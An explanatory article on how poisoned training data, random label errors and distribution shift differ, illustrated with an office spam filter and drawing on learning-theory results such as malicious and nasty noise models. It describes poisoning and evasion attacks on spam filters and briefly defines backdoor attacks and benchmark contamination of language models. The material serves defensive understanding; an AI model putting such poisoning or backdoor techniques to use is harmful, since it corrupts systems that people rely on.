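# Poisoned, contaminated and shifted data in machine learning: how they differ and how to handle each

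## Where training data can go wrong

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer, so bad examples make bad models. Someone may plant bad examples on purpose, which is called *poisoning*. Errors may also enter by accident, for instance through a tired annotator or a faulty sensor, which is *random contamination*. In *distribution shift*, the examples may be good, but the world has changed by the time the model is used. All three problems cause the model to make too many mistakes, but they involve different assumptions and need different repairs, so anyone fixing such a model must first work out which problem it has.

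### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, the learner receives *examples*, each of which pairs an input (an email, say) with a *label* ("spam" or "legitimate"). From these it must find a rule that predicts the labels of inputs it has not seen. A *loss* function scores each prediction. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that a lost business letter costs exactly as much as a missed advertisement. The average loss over the m training examples is the rule's *empirical risk*:

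empirical risk = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example m) / m

*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) means choosing the rule with the lowest empirical risk from all the rules under consideration. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes it as the most important paradigm for learning.

For example, a small office's spam filter might have 1,000 correctly labelled messages, 400 of them spam, and two rules to choose from. The spelling rule flags any message with several misspelled words. It misses 40 spam messages and wrongly flags 10 legitimate ones, for a total of 50 errors. The sender rule flags any message from outside the recipient's address book. It misses 20 spam messages and wrongly flags 60 legitimate ones, for a total of 80. ERM selects the spelling rule, which has an empirical risk of 5%.

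We usually expect a rule that did well on old mail to do well on new mail because we assume that all the messages, old and new, come independently from one fixed source, a probability distribution over labelled messages. Under that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool that Diochnos sets out, shows that the chance of a given rule's error rate in a sample of m messages differing from its true rate by ξ or more is at most 2·exp(−2mξ²). For 1,000 messages and a gap of five percentage points, that limit is about 1.3%. The true rate here is the rate on the source that supplied the sample, so the inequality guarantees nothing about mail from any other source. Diochnos notes that rigorous results usually depend on training and deployment data coming from the same source.

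### Three distributions

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, replace the single source with three. The *clean distribution* is the source of correct examples the learner should learn from. The *training distribution* is the source of the actual training examples, after any corruption. The *deployment distribution* is the source of the data the model receives in use. Poisoning and random contamination make the training distribution differ from the clean one, while shift makes the deployment distribution differ from the clean one.

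Contamination and shift also differ in timing. Contamination happens before the learner makes its decision, so a careful learner may be able to find the damage in the data and undo it. Shift happens after the decision and may leave no trace in the training set. Blanchet and colleagues also list overfitting, where the sample is too small to represent even its own source. More data fixes overfitting but not contamination or shift. For example, ten times as much mail from a corrupted source only gives a more precise estimate of what that corrupted source produces.

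A learner can suffer from both gaps at once, since a filter may learn from mislabelled mail and then face a new kind of spam. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, model this combined case and measure the shift from the clean distribution rather than the training distribution. Practical guidance tends to measure it from the training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US and abroad, describes drift, which it also calls shift, as input data becoming different from the data that originally trained the model. This works well enough if the training data are clean. If they are corrupted, ordinary mail also differs from them, and that difference can be mistaken for drift.

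Comparing the three distributions does not distinguish poisoning from accidental corruption, because both create the same gap. They differ in whether an adversary or chance determines the corruption. Diochnos identifies two differences between them. A poisoner picks which examples to attack and works within a budget fixed in advance, whereas under noise, chance determines whether each example can be corrupted as it arises. In some intermediate formal models, chance picks the examples and an adversary decides what to do with them.

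### One filter, three failures

The office filter's choice between its two rules comes out as follows.

| What happens | Spelling rule's errors in training | Sender rule's errors in training | ERM picks | Error rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 50 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 | Spelling rule | 5% |
| Chance flips 50 labels | about 95 of 1,000 | about 122 of 1,000 | Spelling rule | 5% |
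| A spammer plants 50 messages | 100 of 1,050 | 80 of 1,050 | Sender rule | 8% |
| Spammers' spelling improves after training | 50 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 | Spelling rule | 25% |

In the second row, the staff have mislabelled one message in twenty at random. For each rule, most of the mislabelled messages are ones it classified correctly, which now count as errors. A few are ones it misclassified, and there the wrong label hides a real error. Both rules look worse by a similar amount, and the better one still scores higher.

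Mislabelling can follow a pattern even when it is accidental. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, report that people who classify email get 3% to 7% of it wrong, against less than 0.5% for one of the best filters on a carefully labelled public collection. Web volunteers who relabelled that collection, which consists of messages from the energy company Enron, had an error rate of 6.7%. The published counts for messages with at least two volunteer labels show that the volunteers called about 10.5% of the legitimate mail spam, but only about 4.2% of the spam legitimate. Two volunteer labels for the same message were both wrong 1,467 times, more than three times what independent errors at those rates would produce, so some messages seem to fool people repeatedly. These patterns may partly explain why an earlier experiment, which Cormack and Kołcz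 summarize, found that natural label errors hurt filters more than synthetic ones.

Wrong labels distort evaluation as well as training. Cormack and Kołcz estimate that if 6% of the labels used to grade a filter are wrong, a filter that misclassifies 0.5% of messages could appear to misclassify between 5.5% and 6.5%.

Now suppose that a spammer controls a few mailboxes whose labels feed the filter. The spammer sends them 50 badly spelled messages, all from addresses already in their address books, and marks every one "not spam". The spelling rule gets all 50 wrong and the sender rule gets all 50 right, so ERM switches from the spelling rule to the sender rule. There are no more bad labels than when the staff were careless, but now they all count against the spelling rule. The office loses more legitimate mail than before, and the filter lets through anything from a hijacked account the recipient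 knows, however badly spelled.

Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam, according to Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). Bursztein does not claim that they succeeded. In the laboratory, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages.

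For the last row, the training set is clean again and the spelling rule is the right choice at first. Over the following year, spammers begin to write with language models, until only 160 of every 400 spam messages contain several misspellings. The rule now misses the other 240, even though the training data is unchanged and its labels are still correct. Something similar has happened in practice. According to Columbia Engineering, AI generated more than half of spam by 2025, and attackers used it mainly to remove typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies.

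Data can also shift without an attacker. The NSA gives the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. Another example is a company merger that changes how staff access files, which a security model may then misclassify as an attack.

### What "robust" means

Researchers in this field mean different things by a robust learner. When mail is mislabelled by accident, a robust learner chooses a rule close to the one it would have chosen from correct labels, for nearly all patterns of error. When a spammer plants messages, the target is the same, but the guarantee must hold even for the most damaging set of messages the spammer can plant. Both problems belong to what Blanchet and colleagues call robust statistics, which aims to recover a fact about the clean distribution from corrupted samples.

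Under shift, a robust filter is one whose loss stays tolerable across a range of possible future mail, since there is no uncorrupted original dataset to recover. *Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) aims for this by choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of possible deployment distributions.

In the office filter example, someone worried about bad labels wants to end up with the spelling rule, because it is more accurate on clean mail. Someone worried about next year's spam may well prefer the sender rule. It errs on 8% of messages whether or not spammers can spell, while the spelling rule errs on 5% if they can't and 25% if they can. Both aims can fairly be called robustness, but their optimization problems take opposite forms.

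Security specialists use "robustness" in yet another sense. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, defines it as the ability to withstand attacks on a system's security and privacy. The taxonomy excludes failures that involve no adversary, so a filter could meet this definition and still do badly on carelessly labelled mail.

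### Contamination, noise and evasion

People who evaluate language models use "contamination" for a different problem, in which test questions, often with their answers, leak into the training data. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning*, point out that many language models have been trained on data later used to test them, which makes their scores too high. The leaked examples may be correct, but they make the test less reliable because a model can score well on a question by having seen it before. Random contamination, in contrast, puts wrong or foreign examples into the training data and can make the model itself worse.

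"Noise" also has two meanings. It can refer to errors in the labels, or to cases where the right answer can't be predicted from what the model can see. For example, one colleague may read a weekly newsletter that another regards as spam, and neither is mistaken. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) studied such messages in a large collection of real email and concluded that even an optimal filter will do badly on them unless it accounts for each user's preferences. Some learning theory combines the two meanings by letting the true label be random, as Diochnos mentions. This is convenient for proofs, but in practice the two kinds of noise need different remedies. Rechecking can correct a wrong label, but when users disagree about what counts as spam, the filter needs information about the recipient.

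*Evasion* is an attack on the finished model. A spammer leaves the training data alone and disguises a message so that the filter misclassifies it. Bursztein recounts how one spammer noticed that when an email carried the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable web domains, which might make the classifier more likely to accept the message. Such an attack exploits how the learned rule handles inputs designed to fool it, so it can work even when the training set is clean, and checking where the training examples came from won't stop it.

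Evasion and distribution shift can overlap. Blanchet and colleagues count deliberate manipulation at deployment among the causes of distribution shift. This is reasonable because, although one disguised message is an evasion, the mail as a whole has changed once thousands of spammers adopt the same disguise. The well-spelled spam in the office example could be called either. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker plants training examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears, and later puts the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Backdoors still count as poisoning because the trigger would have no special effect without the planted examples.

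## Stating what an adversary or an accident may change

In the office example, the careless staff and the spammer each put 50 wrong labels into the training data, but only the spammer's labels made the filter choose the wrong rule. The number of bad examples is therefore not enough to describe the threat to a learner. A *threat model* specifies who or what may change the data, which examples, how, how many, and with what knowledge. Every proof that a learner tolerates bad data assumes a threat model, often in a single line of notation. The proof gives little assurance if the real source of bad data has capabilities that the threat model leaves out.

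### What a threat model has to settle

The most important factor is how the damaged examples are chosen. If they are chosen at random, the damage spreads over the data roughly in proportion to how common each kind of example is. An adversary can instead concentrate the damage on one kind, such as invoices in a dataset of messages.

A threat model must also state what an adversary or accident may change. Careless labelling changes only the labels. A spammer with a few mailboxes can add messages with any content and any label, but can't delete mail from other people's mailboxes. Someone who can edit the stored training set can change labels and add or delete messages. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) covers all these cases by assigning a weight to every possible change and limiting the adversary's total weight to an average of 1 per example.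 If every change has a weight of 20, the limit for 1,000 messages is 1,000, which allows 50 changes, or 5% of the data. Forbidden changes have infinite weight, such as changes to a message's text when the adversary can only alter labels.

The amount of corruption can be specified as a fixed number of examples or as a rate. At a rate of 5%, each example has a 5% chance of being corrupted, so a sample of 1,000 has 50 corrupted examples on average but could easily have 40 or 60. The choice between a fixed number and a rate hardly matters in large samples.

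As for timing, an *oblivious* adversary must commit to a plan before anyone draws the sample, while an *adaptive* adversary sees the sample first.

Adversaries may also differ in how much they know about the learner. The NIST (2025) taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge, and Vassilev's slides on it list control of the training set separately from control of the model, control of the source code and the ability to query the model. Learning theorists usually assume the adversary knows nearly everything. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, studies an adversary that has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule, the clean distribution and the learner's internal state. Spammers know less than that, but a guarantee against such an adversary doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

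### Six models, from coin flips to free choice

Suppose the office trains its filter on ten messages. Messages 2, 3, 7 and 8 are genuine invoices, 4, 5 and 9 are other legitimate mail, and 1, 6 and 10 are spam. In every model below except nasty noise, chance determines which messages can be corrupted. In this example they are 4, 5, 6 and 10, the same positions as in an illustration by Diochnos. Four in ten is a lot, but it makes the differences between the models easy to see.

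| Model | Who picks the examples | What may change | What could happen to the ten messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Chance, at one rate | The label, which always flips | 4 and 5 become "spam"; 6 and 10 become "legitimate" |
| Massart noise | Chance, at a rate that depends on the message | The label, which always flips | The same flips, but confusing messages are at greater risk |
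| Malicious label noise | Chance, at one rate | The label, if the adversary wants | The adversary flips 6 and 10 and leaves 4 and 5 correct |
| Huber contamination | Chance, at one rate | The whole example | Four random draws from one fixed batch of junk replace 4, 5, 6 and 10 |
| Malicious noise | Chance, at one rate | The whole example | The adversary replaces 4, 5, 6 and 10 with copies of the invoices marked "spam"; the real invoices survive |
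| Nasty noise | The adversary, after seeing all ten | The whole example | The adversary marks 2, 3, 7 and 8 "spam"; no correctly labelled invoice survives |

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced *random classification noise*, which flips each label independently with the same probability η. This rate must be below one half, because at one half the labels give no information about the true ones. At any lower rate, a learner can still learn if it has enough data.

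*Massart noise* keeps the independent flips but gives each message its own rate, with a ceiling below one half. This suits human labellers better, because some messages are harder than others. It would help to explain why the volunteers who relabelled the Enron mail so often got the same message wrong. It may still be too optimistic, because if most people mistake a certain newsletter for spam, its rate is above one half and the model doesn't apply. A simpler variant, class-conditional noise, has one rate for spam and another for legitimate mail, which would fit the volunteers' 4.2% and 10.5%.

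Under *malicious label noise*, the adversary can flip the label or leave it correct each time it has an opportunity. Diochnos shows that ERM needs no more data in this case than under random flips, as long as the set of rules is finite and includes one that is always right on clean data. When the adversary leaves a label correct instead of flipping it, the perfect rule makes one fewer error. A worse rule makes at most one fewer, so leaving the label correct never helps it overtake the perfect rule.

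*Huber contamination* lets whole examples change. Each example has a fixed probability of coming from another distribution instead of the clean one. The other distribution can be anything, including one an adversary designed, but it must stay the same throughout. A broken sensor that returns zeros fits this model, as does a spammer who writes one template and never revises it.

Under *malicious noise*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, chance selects which examples the adversary may replace. The adversary can replace them with anything and can react to the examples so far, but doesn't know which examples will come next. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the name *strong malicious noise* for a version in which chance still selects the examples, but the adversary sees the whole sample and which examples it may replace before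 choosing the replacements.

*Nasty noise* removes that last restriction. In *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999), the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace.

An adversary in one model can usually imitate the models higher up in the table. For example, suppose malicious label noise lets the adversary change the labels of 20% of messages, chosen at random. If the adversary flips a particular message's label only a quarter of the times it can, that message has a Massart rate of 5%. Huber contamination doesn't quite fit this order. Unlike malicious label noise, it can change whole messages, but it can't respond to earlier examples as malicious label noise can.

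### Where noise ends and poisoning begins

Diochnos classes a model as poisoning if the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt and has a budget fixed in advance. Nasty noise meets both conditions, so it is poisoning despite its name, while the other five models are noise. In one version of malicious noise, however, the adversary gets a fixed budget for a finished dataset, and Diochnos counts that version as poisoning too.

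Whether the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt seems to be a more useful test than whether its budget is fixed. In the definition that Blanc and colleagues use, the nasty adversary has no fixed budget, because the number of corrupted examples varies from sample to sample, as it does under malicious noise. But choice makes a large practical difference. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training messages are invoices, and the filter gives all invoices whichever label most of them carry. An adversary who can change any 51 labels marks 51 invoices as spam, and the filter then blocks every invoice. Corrupting 5.1% of the labels causes errors on 10% of the mail. If the 51 messages had been picked at random, about five would have been invoices, and the filter would still accept every invoice. Diochnos constructs an attack of this kind that defeats ERM with a budget only slightly more than half the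 error rate the user is willing to accept.

Older theory sometimes uses the same model for adversaries and accidents. Bshouty and colleagues called their adversarial model noise, and Kearns and Li used an adversary to represent accidents such as an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable transmission equipment or a hardware error. Kearns and Li wanted guarantees that hold even when a rare fault corrupts data in ways nobody predicted. They also argue that an adversary who may alter a fixed share of the whole sample is a realistic model of error bursts, in which equipment malfunctions repeatedly for a short time.

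The words "malicious" and "noise" in a theorem don't indicate whether anyone is attacking. For example, if a spammer hijacks a random 5% of the mailboxes that report to a spam filter, the data is poisoned in the ordinary sense, and malicious noise describes the attack well.

### A limit that more data cannot lift

Kearns and Li proved that a learner can't guarantee an error rate below ε if malicious noise corrupts a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more of its examples. Here ε is the error rate that the user will accept on clean data, and it must be less than one half. For ε = 0.1, the limit on corrupted examples is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. As Kearns and Li explain it, anyone who wants 90% accuracy needs data with less than about 10% error.

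The original proof uses separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos gives a version with a single source, which works like this for the spam filter:

1. Take two rules that agree on one kind of message and disagree on another. Both rules block lottery scams, but rule A also blocks invoices, while rule B accepts them.
2. Let the clean distribution produce only these two kinds of message: scams with probability 1 − ε and invoices with probability ε. A rule that gets invoices wrong has an error rate of ε, which is already too high, and a rule that gets scams wrong does even worse. The learner must get both right.
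3. Give the adversary a simple strategy. At every opening, the adversary inserts an invoice with the wrong label, which is "legitimate" if rule A is correct and "spam" if rule B is correct.
4. Work out what the learner receives. It gets scams with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε), correctly labelled invoices with probability (1 − η)ε, and wrongly labelled invoices with probability η.
5. Choose η so that right and wrong invoice labels are equally common. This requires (1 − η)ε = η, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε).

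With ε = 0.1, every 1,100 messages contain on average 900 scams, 100 invoices marked "spam" and 100 invoices marked "legitimate". These proportions are the same whether rule A or rule B is correct, so a learner cannot tell from the data which rule is correct. A learner that usually picks A when A is correct will pick A just as often when B is correct, and will then usually be wrong. More messages would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. If the corruption rate is above the limit, the adversary can return honest examples at some of its chances to corrupt the data, and the same argument applies.

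The proof depends on the adversary's ability to create invoices. An adversary who could only change labels would be limited to the invoices that arrived anyway. Out of 1,100 messages, about 110 would be invoices, and the adversary would by chance be able to relabel about 10 of them, so the learner would see 100 correct labels and 10 wrong ones. Learners can therefore tolerate far more label noise than malicious noise.

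The proof also applies only if the finished rule always gives the same answer to the same message. Blanc and colleagues note that randomized rules can beat the limits for fixed ones. In this example, a filter that tossed a coin for every invoice would be wrong on only 5% of the mail, but the office still wouldn't know whether to pay its invoices.

The limit is for the worst clean distribution, so a learner may do better on real mail. Kearns and Li also show that a rule that disagrees with nearly the fewest examples in a large enough sample is good enough whenever η is below ε/4, which is 2.5% for 90% accuracy, though finding that rule may take impractically long. Closer to the limit, a learner also needs much more data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that it needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the distance between the corruption rate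 and the limit, and d (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the set of rules is. For ε = 0.1, raising corruption from 5.1% to 8.1% cuts Δ from about four percentage points to one, which multiplies the first term by sixteen and the second by four.

### What the adversary gains by seeing the sample

Under nasty noise, unlike ordinary malicious noise, the adversary can see the whole sample in advance and choose which clean examples to remove.

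An adversary gains little from seeing the sample. Blanc and Valiant prove that, for every kind of corruption their framework covers, a learner can cancel this advantage by collecting a larger sample and training on a random part of it. An adversary may be able to exploit coincidences in a particular set of 1,000 messages, but this is much harder when it doesn't know which 1,000 the learner will use from a far larger set. The result also implies that hiding the training data from an opponent adds little protection in principle.

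Subsampling requires a larger sample. In the general theorem, its size grows with the fourth power of the original, so 1,000 messages would become a trillion before counting the other factors. No office will collect that many, although Blanc and Valiant recommend trying subsampling when nobody is sure which threat model applies. Some increase is unavoidable. In one of their examples, a source produces an unknown number of different values, up to a million, all equally often, and the learner must estimate how many there are. Roughly a thousand examples are enough if the adversary must plan the removals before seeing the sample, but the learner needs roughly a million if the adversary sees it first. They also report that other researchers later built a task with infinitely many possible values that a learner can solve from a finite sample against an oblivious adversary but not against an adaptive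 one.

### When malicious and nasty noise come apart

The power to remove clean examples is harder to counter. Blanc and colleagues study how much it harms a learner that must finish in a reasonable time. The question is less interesting when time is unlimited, because the learner can then search through all the rules and keep the error roughly proportional to η under both kinds of noise.

Malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent if the learner has to work for every possible clean distribution. Whenever an efficient algorithm can learn a set of rules under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm can learn it under nasty noise at the same rate. If the adversary removes half of the invoices from an office's mail, the remaining mail looks like clean mail from an office that receives fewer invoices, so a learner that works for every office still works. The adversary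 can otherwise only add bad examples, which the learner already tolerates.

The guaranteed error is higher under nasty noise than under malicious noise by roughly the corruption rate η, even though the two models are "equivalent". At 5% corruption, the best general error guarantee for fixed rules is about 5.3% under malicious noise and about 10% under nasty noise.

If the learner only has to work for one known clean distribution, the argument fails, because removing examples produces a distribution that the learner was not built for. In this setting, for any factor r, Blanc and colleagues construct a set of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy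 to compute but hard to reverse.

In the ten-message sample, the adversary under malicious noise could only add invoices marked "spam" next to the genuine ones marked "legitimate". The contradiction showed that someone had tampered with the invoices, though not which label was right. Under nasty noise, the adversary relabelled the originals and left no contradiction. In the construction by Blanc and colleagues, the labels spell out a secret key in an error-correcting code, and a learner needs the key to predict the remaining labels. The learner can recover the key even when contradictory labels make many of its bits illegible. But the encoded keys contain so few 1s that a nasty adversary can change every 1 to a 0, which leaves the same string of 0s whatever the key was.

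Some learners ignore such contradictions. If adding the same message twice, once as "spam" and once as "legitimate", never changes what a learner produces, the gap between the two noise models is at most a factor of about two. An efficient learner of this type that tolerates 4% malicious noise can be used to build one that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below 2%. This works because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using two corruptions instead of one. The first cancels a genuine invoice by repeating it with the opposite label, and the second adds a fake.

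Someone choosing a threat model should therefore ask whether an opponent can alter or remove good examples. A spammer who only sends and reports mail cannot, so malicious noise or Huber contamination describes the threat fairly well. Nasty noise is the right model for an intruder who can edit the labelling database. If a defence has a guarantee only against malicious noise, whether the guarantee carries over to nasty noise depends on what it assumes about clean data. A guarantee for all distributions carries over, though with a modified algorithm, more data and a larger error. A guarantee that assumes, say, that clean measurements follow a bell curve may not carry over at all. The proof of this gap uses artificial rules, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether natural problems have a similar one. The result is a reason to check a defence's assumptions, but it does not show that ordinary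 filters fail.

### Corruption rates that differ by source

Most of these models use one corruption rate for every example, but training data usually come from several sources, some more reliable than others. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) extends Huber contamination by giving each example its own known probability of corruption and by allowing the corrupted examples to depend on the clean ones.

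They find that a very simple method for estimating the average of a bounded quantity is close to the best possible. The method discards every example whose corruption rate is above a threshold t and averages the rest. Its squared error is roughly proportional to 1/N + t², where N is the number of examples that remain. Raising t reduces the first term by keeping more data, but increases the second by letting in more corruption.

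Suppose the office wants to estimate what share of its incoming mail is spam. It has 100 messages labelled by a specialist (1% corrupted), 2,000 labelled by staff (5%) and 20,000 labelled by members of the public (30%). Using only the specialist's messages gives 1/100 + 0.01², or about 0.0101. Adding the staff's messages gives 1/2,100 + 0.05², or about 0.0030. Adding the public's messages gives 1/22,100 + 0.3², or about 0.0900, which is thirty times worse, so the office should leave out the 20,000 messages the public labelled. No other method could improve on the best threshold by more than a constant factor, although for bell-shaped data with many dimensions, Chaudhuri and colleagues leave a gap between what their method achieves and what they prove impossible.

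A *trusted set* is a small collection of examples whose origin and labels someone has checked. Having one is a special case in which those examples have a corruption rate of zero and the rest may have a rate close to 1. Robust estimation is impossible in general if every example has a corruption rate of one half or more, but a small trusted set can make it possible even when most of the other data are corrupted.

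The office needs only rough estimates of the rates, which it can often get from past performance. Past performance is a weaker guide against an adversary, because a spammer who learns which source the office relies on has good reason to target it. The model also assumes that examples are corrupted by chance, independently of each other. But a hijacked account can corrupt all 500 of its labels at once, and an average rate of 5% across accounts would hide this. In that case the office would do better to estimate how likely each account is to be corrupted, rather than each message.

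## Learning from data with random label errors

If every label has the same chance of being wrong, a learner can still find the best model, but it needs more data. This no longer holds when some kinds of examples are mislabeled more often than others, as usually happens when people assign the labels.

### Why the best model still looks best

A spam filter can disagree with a label in two ways: the label is right and the filter is wrong, or the label is wrong and the filter is right. (If both are wrong, they agree, since there are only two classes.) Suppose the filter's true error rate is R and chance flips each label with probability η. The first kind of disagreement then has probability (1 − η)R and the second η(1 − R), which add up to:

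observed error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

With η = 0.2, a filter with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23% of the labels, and one with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 26%. Both figures are much higher than the true error rates, but the better filter still disagrees with fewer labels. The same is true of any two filters as long as η is below one half, because 1 − 2η is then positive. Diochnos credits the result to Angluin and Laird and notes that it holds even if none of the available rules is perfect.

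### The cost in data

The gap between the two filters has shrunk from five percentage points to three. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows as one over the gap squared. Random flips at rate η multiply every gap by 1 − 2η, so they multiply the data needed by about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 times at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Diochnos gives a full guarantee for a finite set of K rules, one of which is always right on clean data. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM finds a rule whose true error is below ε if the number of examples is at least:

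2 ln(2K/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

For 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 8,500 examples with clean labels, 23,500 at 20% noise and 212,000 at 40%. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, and Diochnos mentions a sharper bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

Even with enough data, the best rule can be hard to find. For some simple kinds of rule, such as "flag a message if it contains all of these words", finding the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Diochnos points out that an algorithm can learn these rules efficiently without minimizing disagreements.

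### From noisy labels to a tested model

Someone with noisy labels should first estimate how often the labels are wrong, then correct either them or the loss, train the model, and check it on a trusted set.

The most dependable way to estimate the error rates is to have a specialist recheck a random sample of the training data. If the specialist finds 400 legitimate messages in the sample and 40 of them were labelled spam, the estimated error rate for legitimate messages is 10%, give or take about three percentage points. The sample must be random because a specialist who rechecks only easy messages will underestimate the error rate.

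If nobody can recheck the labels, a learner can sometimes estimate the noise rate from how often the candidate rules disagree with them. When labels are flipped at random at rate η, a perfect rule disagrees with a share η of them, so the lowest disagreement rate among the rules estimates η. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries upper limits of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time, until the best rule's disagreement rate is safely below the limit. For 1,000 rules and a true noise rate of 20%, it would probably reject 1/4 after 362 examples and accept 3/8 after another 1,534. The accepted limit is safe to use but can be well above the true rate. A learner that plans for 37.5% noise will collect 16 times as much data as for clean labels, when 2.8 times would be enough. If no rule is perfect, the procedure also counts some of the rules' own mistakes as label noise.

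When error rates differ between classes, the learner needs a table of those rates. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) estimates this table from noisy examples alone. It assumes that errors depend only on the true class, and that a message is more likely to receive a given label if it belongs to that class than if it belongs to any other. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) picks out examples that seem correctly labelled, trains a model on them, and uses the model's predictions in place of the missing true labels. If the examples it picks are mostly easy ones, the estimates may be poor for the rest.

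The next step is to correct the loss. Uniform flips don't require this, but class-dependent flips can change which rule looks best. In the office example, the spelling rule misses 40 spam messages and wrongly flags 10 of the 600 legitimate ones, while the sender rule misses 20 and wrongly flags 60. If 40% of the legitimate messages, chosen at random, are labelled "spam" and all the spam is labelled correctly, the spelling rule disagrees with about 282 labels and the sender rule with about 272, so ERM chooses the sender rule. Wrongly flagging legitimate messages now adds much less to the measured error than it should, because those messages are often labelled "spam" too.

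In 2013, Natarajan and co-authors proposed a correction, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) summarizes. Let e(spam) be the share of spam labelled legitimate and e(legitimate) the share of legitimate mail labelled spam. For each message, the corrected loss is:

[(1 − e(other class)) × loss if the label is right − e(labelled class) × loss if the label is wrong] / (1 − e(spam) − e(legitimate))

In this example, e(legitimate) is 0.4 and e(spam) is 0. A rule that accepts a message labelled "spam" gets a loss of 1, as usual. For a message labelled "legitimate", the loss is 1.67 if the rule flags it and −0.67 if the rule accepts it. For a truly legitimate message that the rule accepts, the average loss is 0.6 × (−0.67) + 0.4 × 1 = 0, the same as with the right label. If the rule flags it, the average is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1. Over all 1,000 messages, the expected totals return to 50 for the spelling rule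 and 80 for the sender rule.

The correction is only as good as the error-rate estimates, and *Peer Loss Functions* calls the need for these estimates a bottleneck in practice. The correction also makes total losses more variable, because individual losses range from −0.67 to 1.67 instead of 0 to 1, so the learner still needs extra data.

The alternative is to correct the labels. Rechecking all of them is expensive, so a common approach is to train a first model and recheck the examples where its predictions differ most strongly from the labels. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared ways of choosing these examples in image and tabular data. No method was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged the model's predictions over all of training and measured how much higher the model scored the top alternative class than the given label.

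After training, testing the model on the trusted set shows whether these methods have helped. The set can be fairly small. On 500 checked messages, a filter with a true error rate of 5% would make about 25 mistakes and one with a rate of 10% about 50, so the worse filter would seldom do better by chance. The test messages should be separate from those used to estimate the label error rates or tune the model.

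### Errors that depend on the message

Neither the ranking argument nor the class-based correction holds if some messages are more confusing than others. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of the mail and people mislabel 40% of them, but label everything else correctly. Filter A classifies every newsletter correctly but misclassifies other messages that make up 5% of all mail. Filter B gets every newsletter wrong and everything else right, so its true error rate is 10%. Filter A disagrees with 9% of the labels: the 4% that are wrong and the 5% where the filter is wrong. Filter B disagrees with only 6%, the correctly labelled newsletters. ERM therefore selects filter B, which makes twice as many mistakes, and more data makes this outcome more likely.

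A perfect filter would still score best here, because it disagrees with only 4% of the labels. But if people mislabelled 60% of the newsletters, the perfect filter would disagree with 6% of all labels and filter B with 4%. Asking more people of the same kind wouldn't help, since most of them would make the same mistake. The office would need a specialist or the recipients to label some newsletters.

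### How large networks memorize wrong labels

A large neural network can reproduce arbitrary mistakes in its training data, which a small set of rules can't do. It goes through the data in repeated passes called *epochs*. In early epochs it tends to learn patterns that many examples share. Later it can also fit individual wrong labels, which is known as *memorization*.

Test accuracy can fall sharply as a network keeps training on wrong labels. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) trained ordinary networks for 100 epochs on photographs with artificially corrupted labels. In nine settings, accuracy on the test images ended 28 to 56 percentage points below its peak. In one of them, it fell from 91.13% to 62.93%.

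Networks can learn something even from labels that are all wrong. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) gave every handwritten digit in a training set a random incorrect label. The trained network named only 0.5% of the test digits correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned enough about the digits to avoid the right answer.

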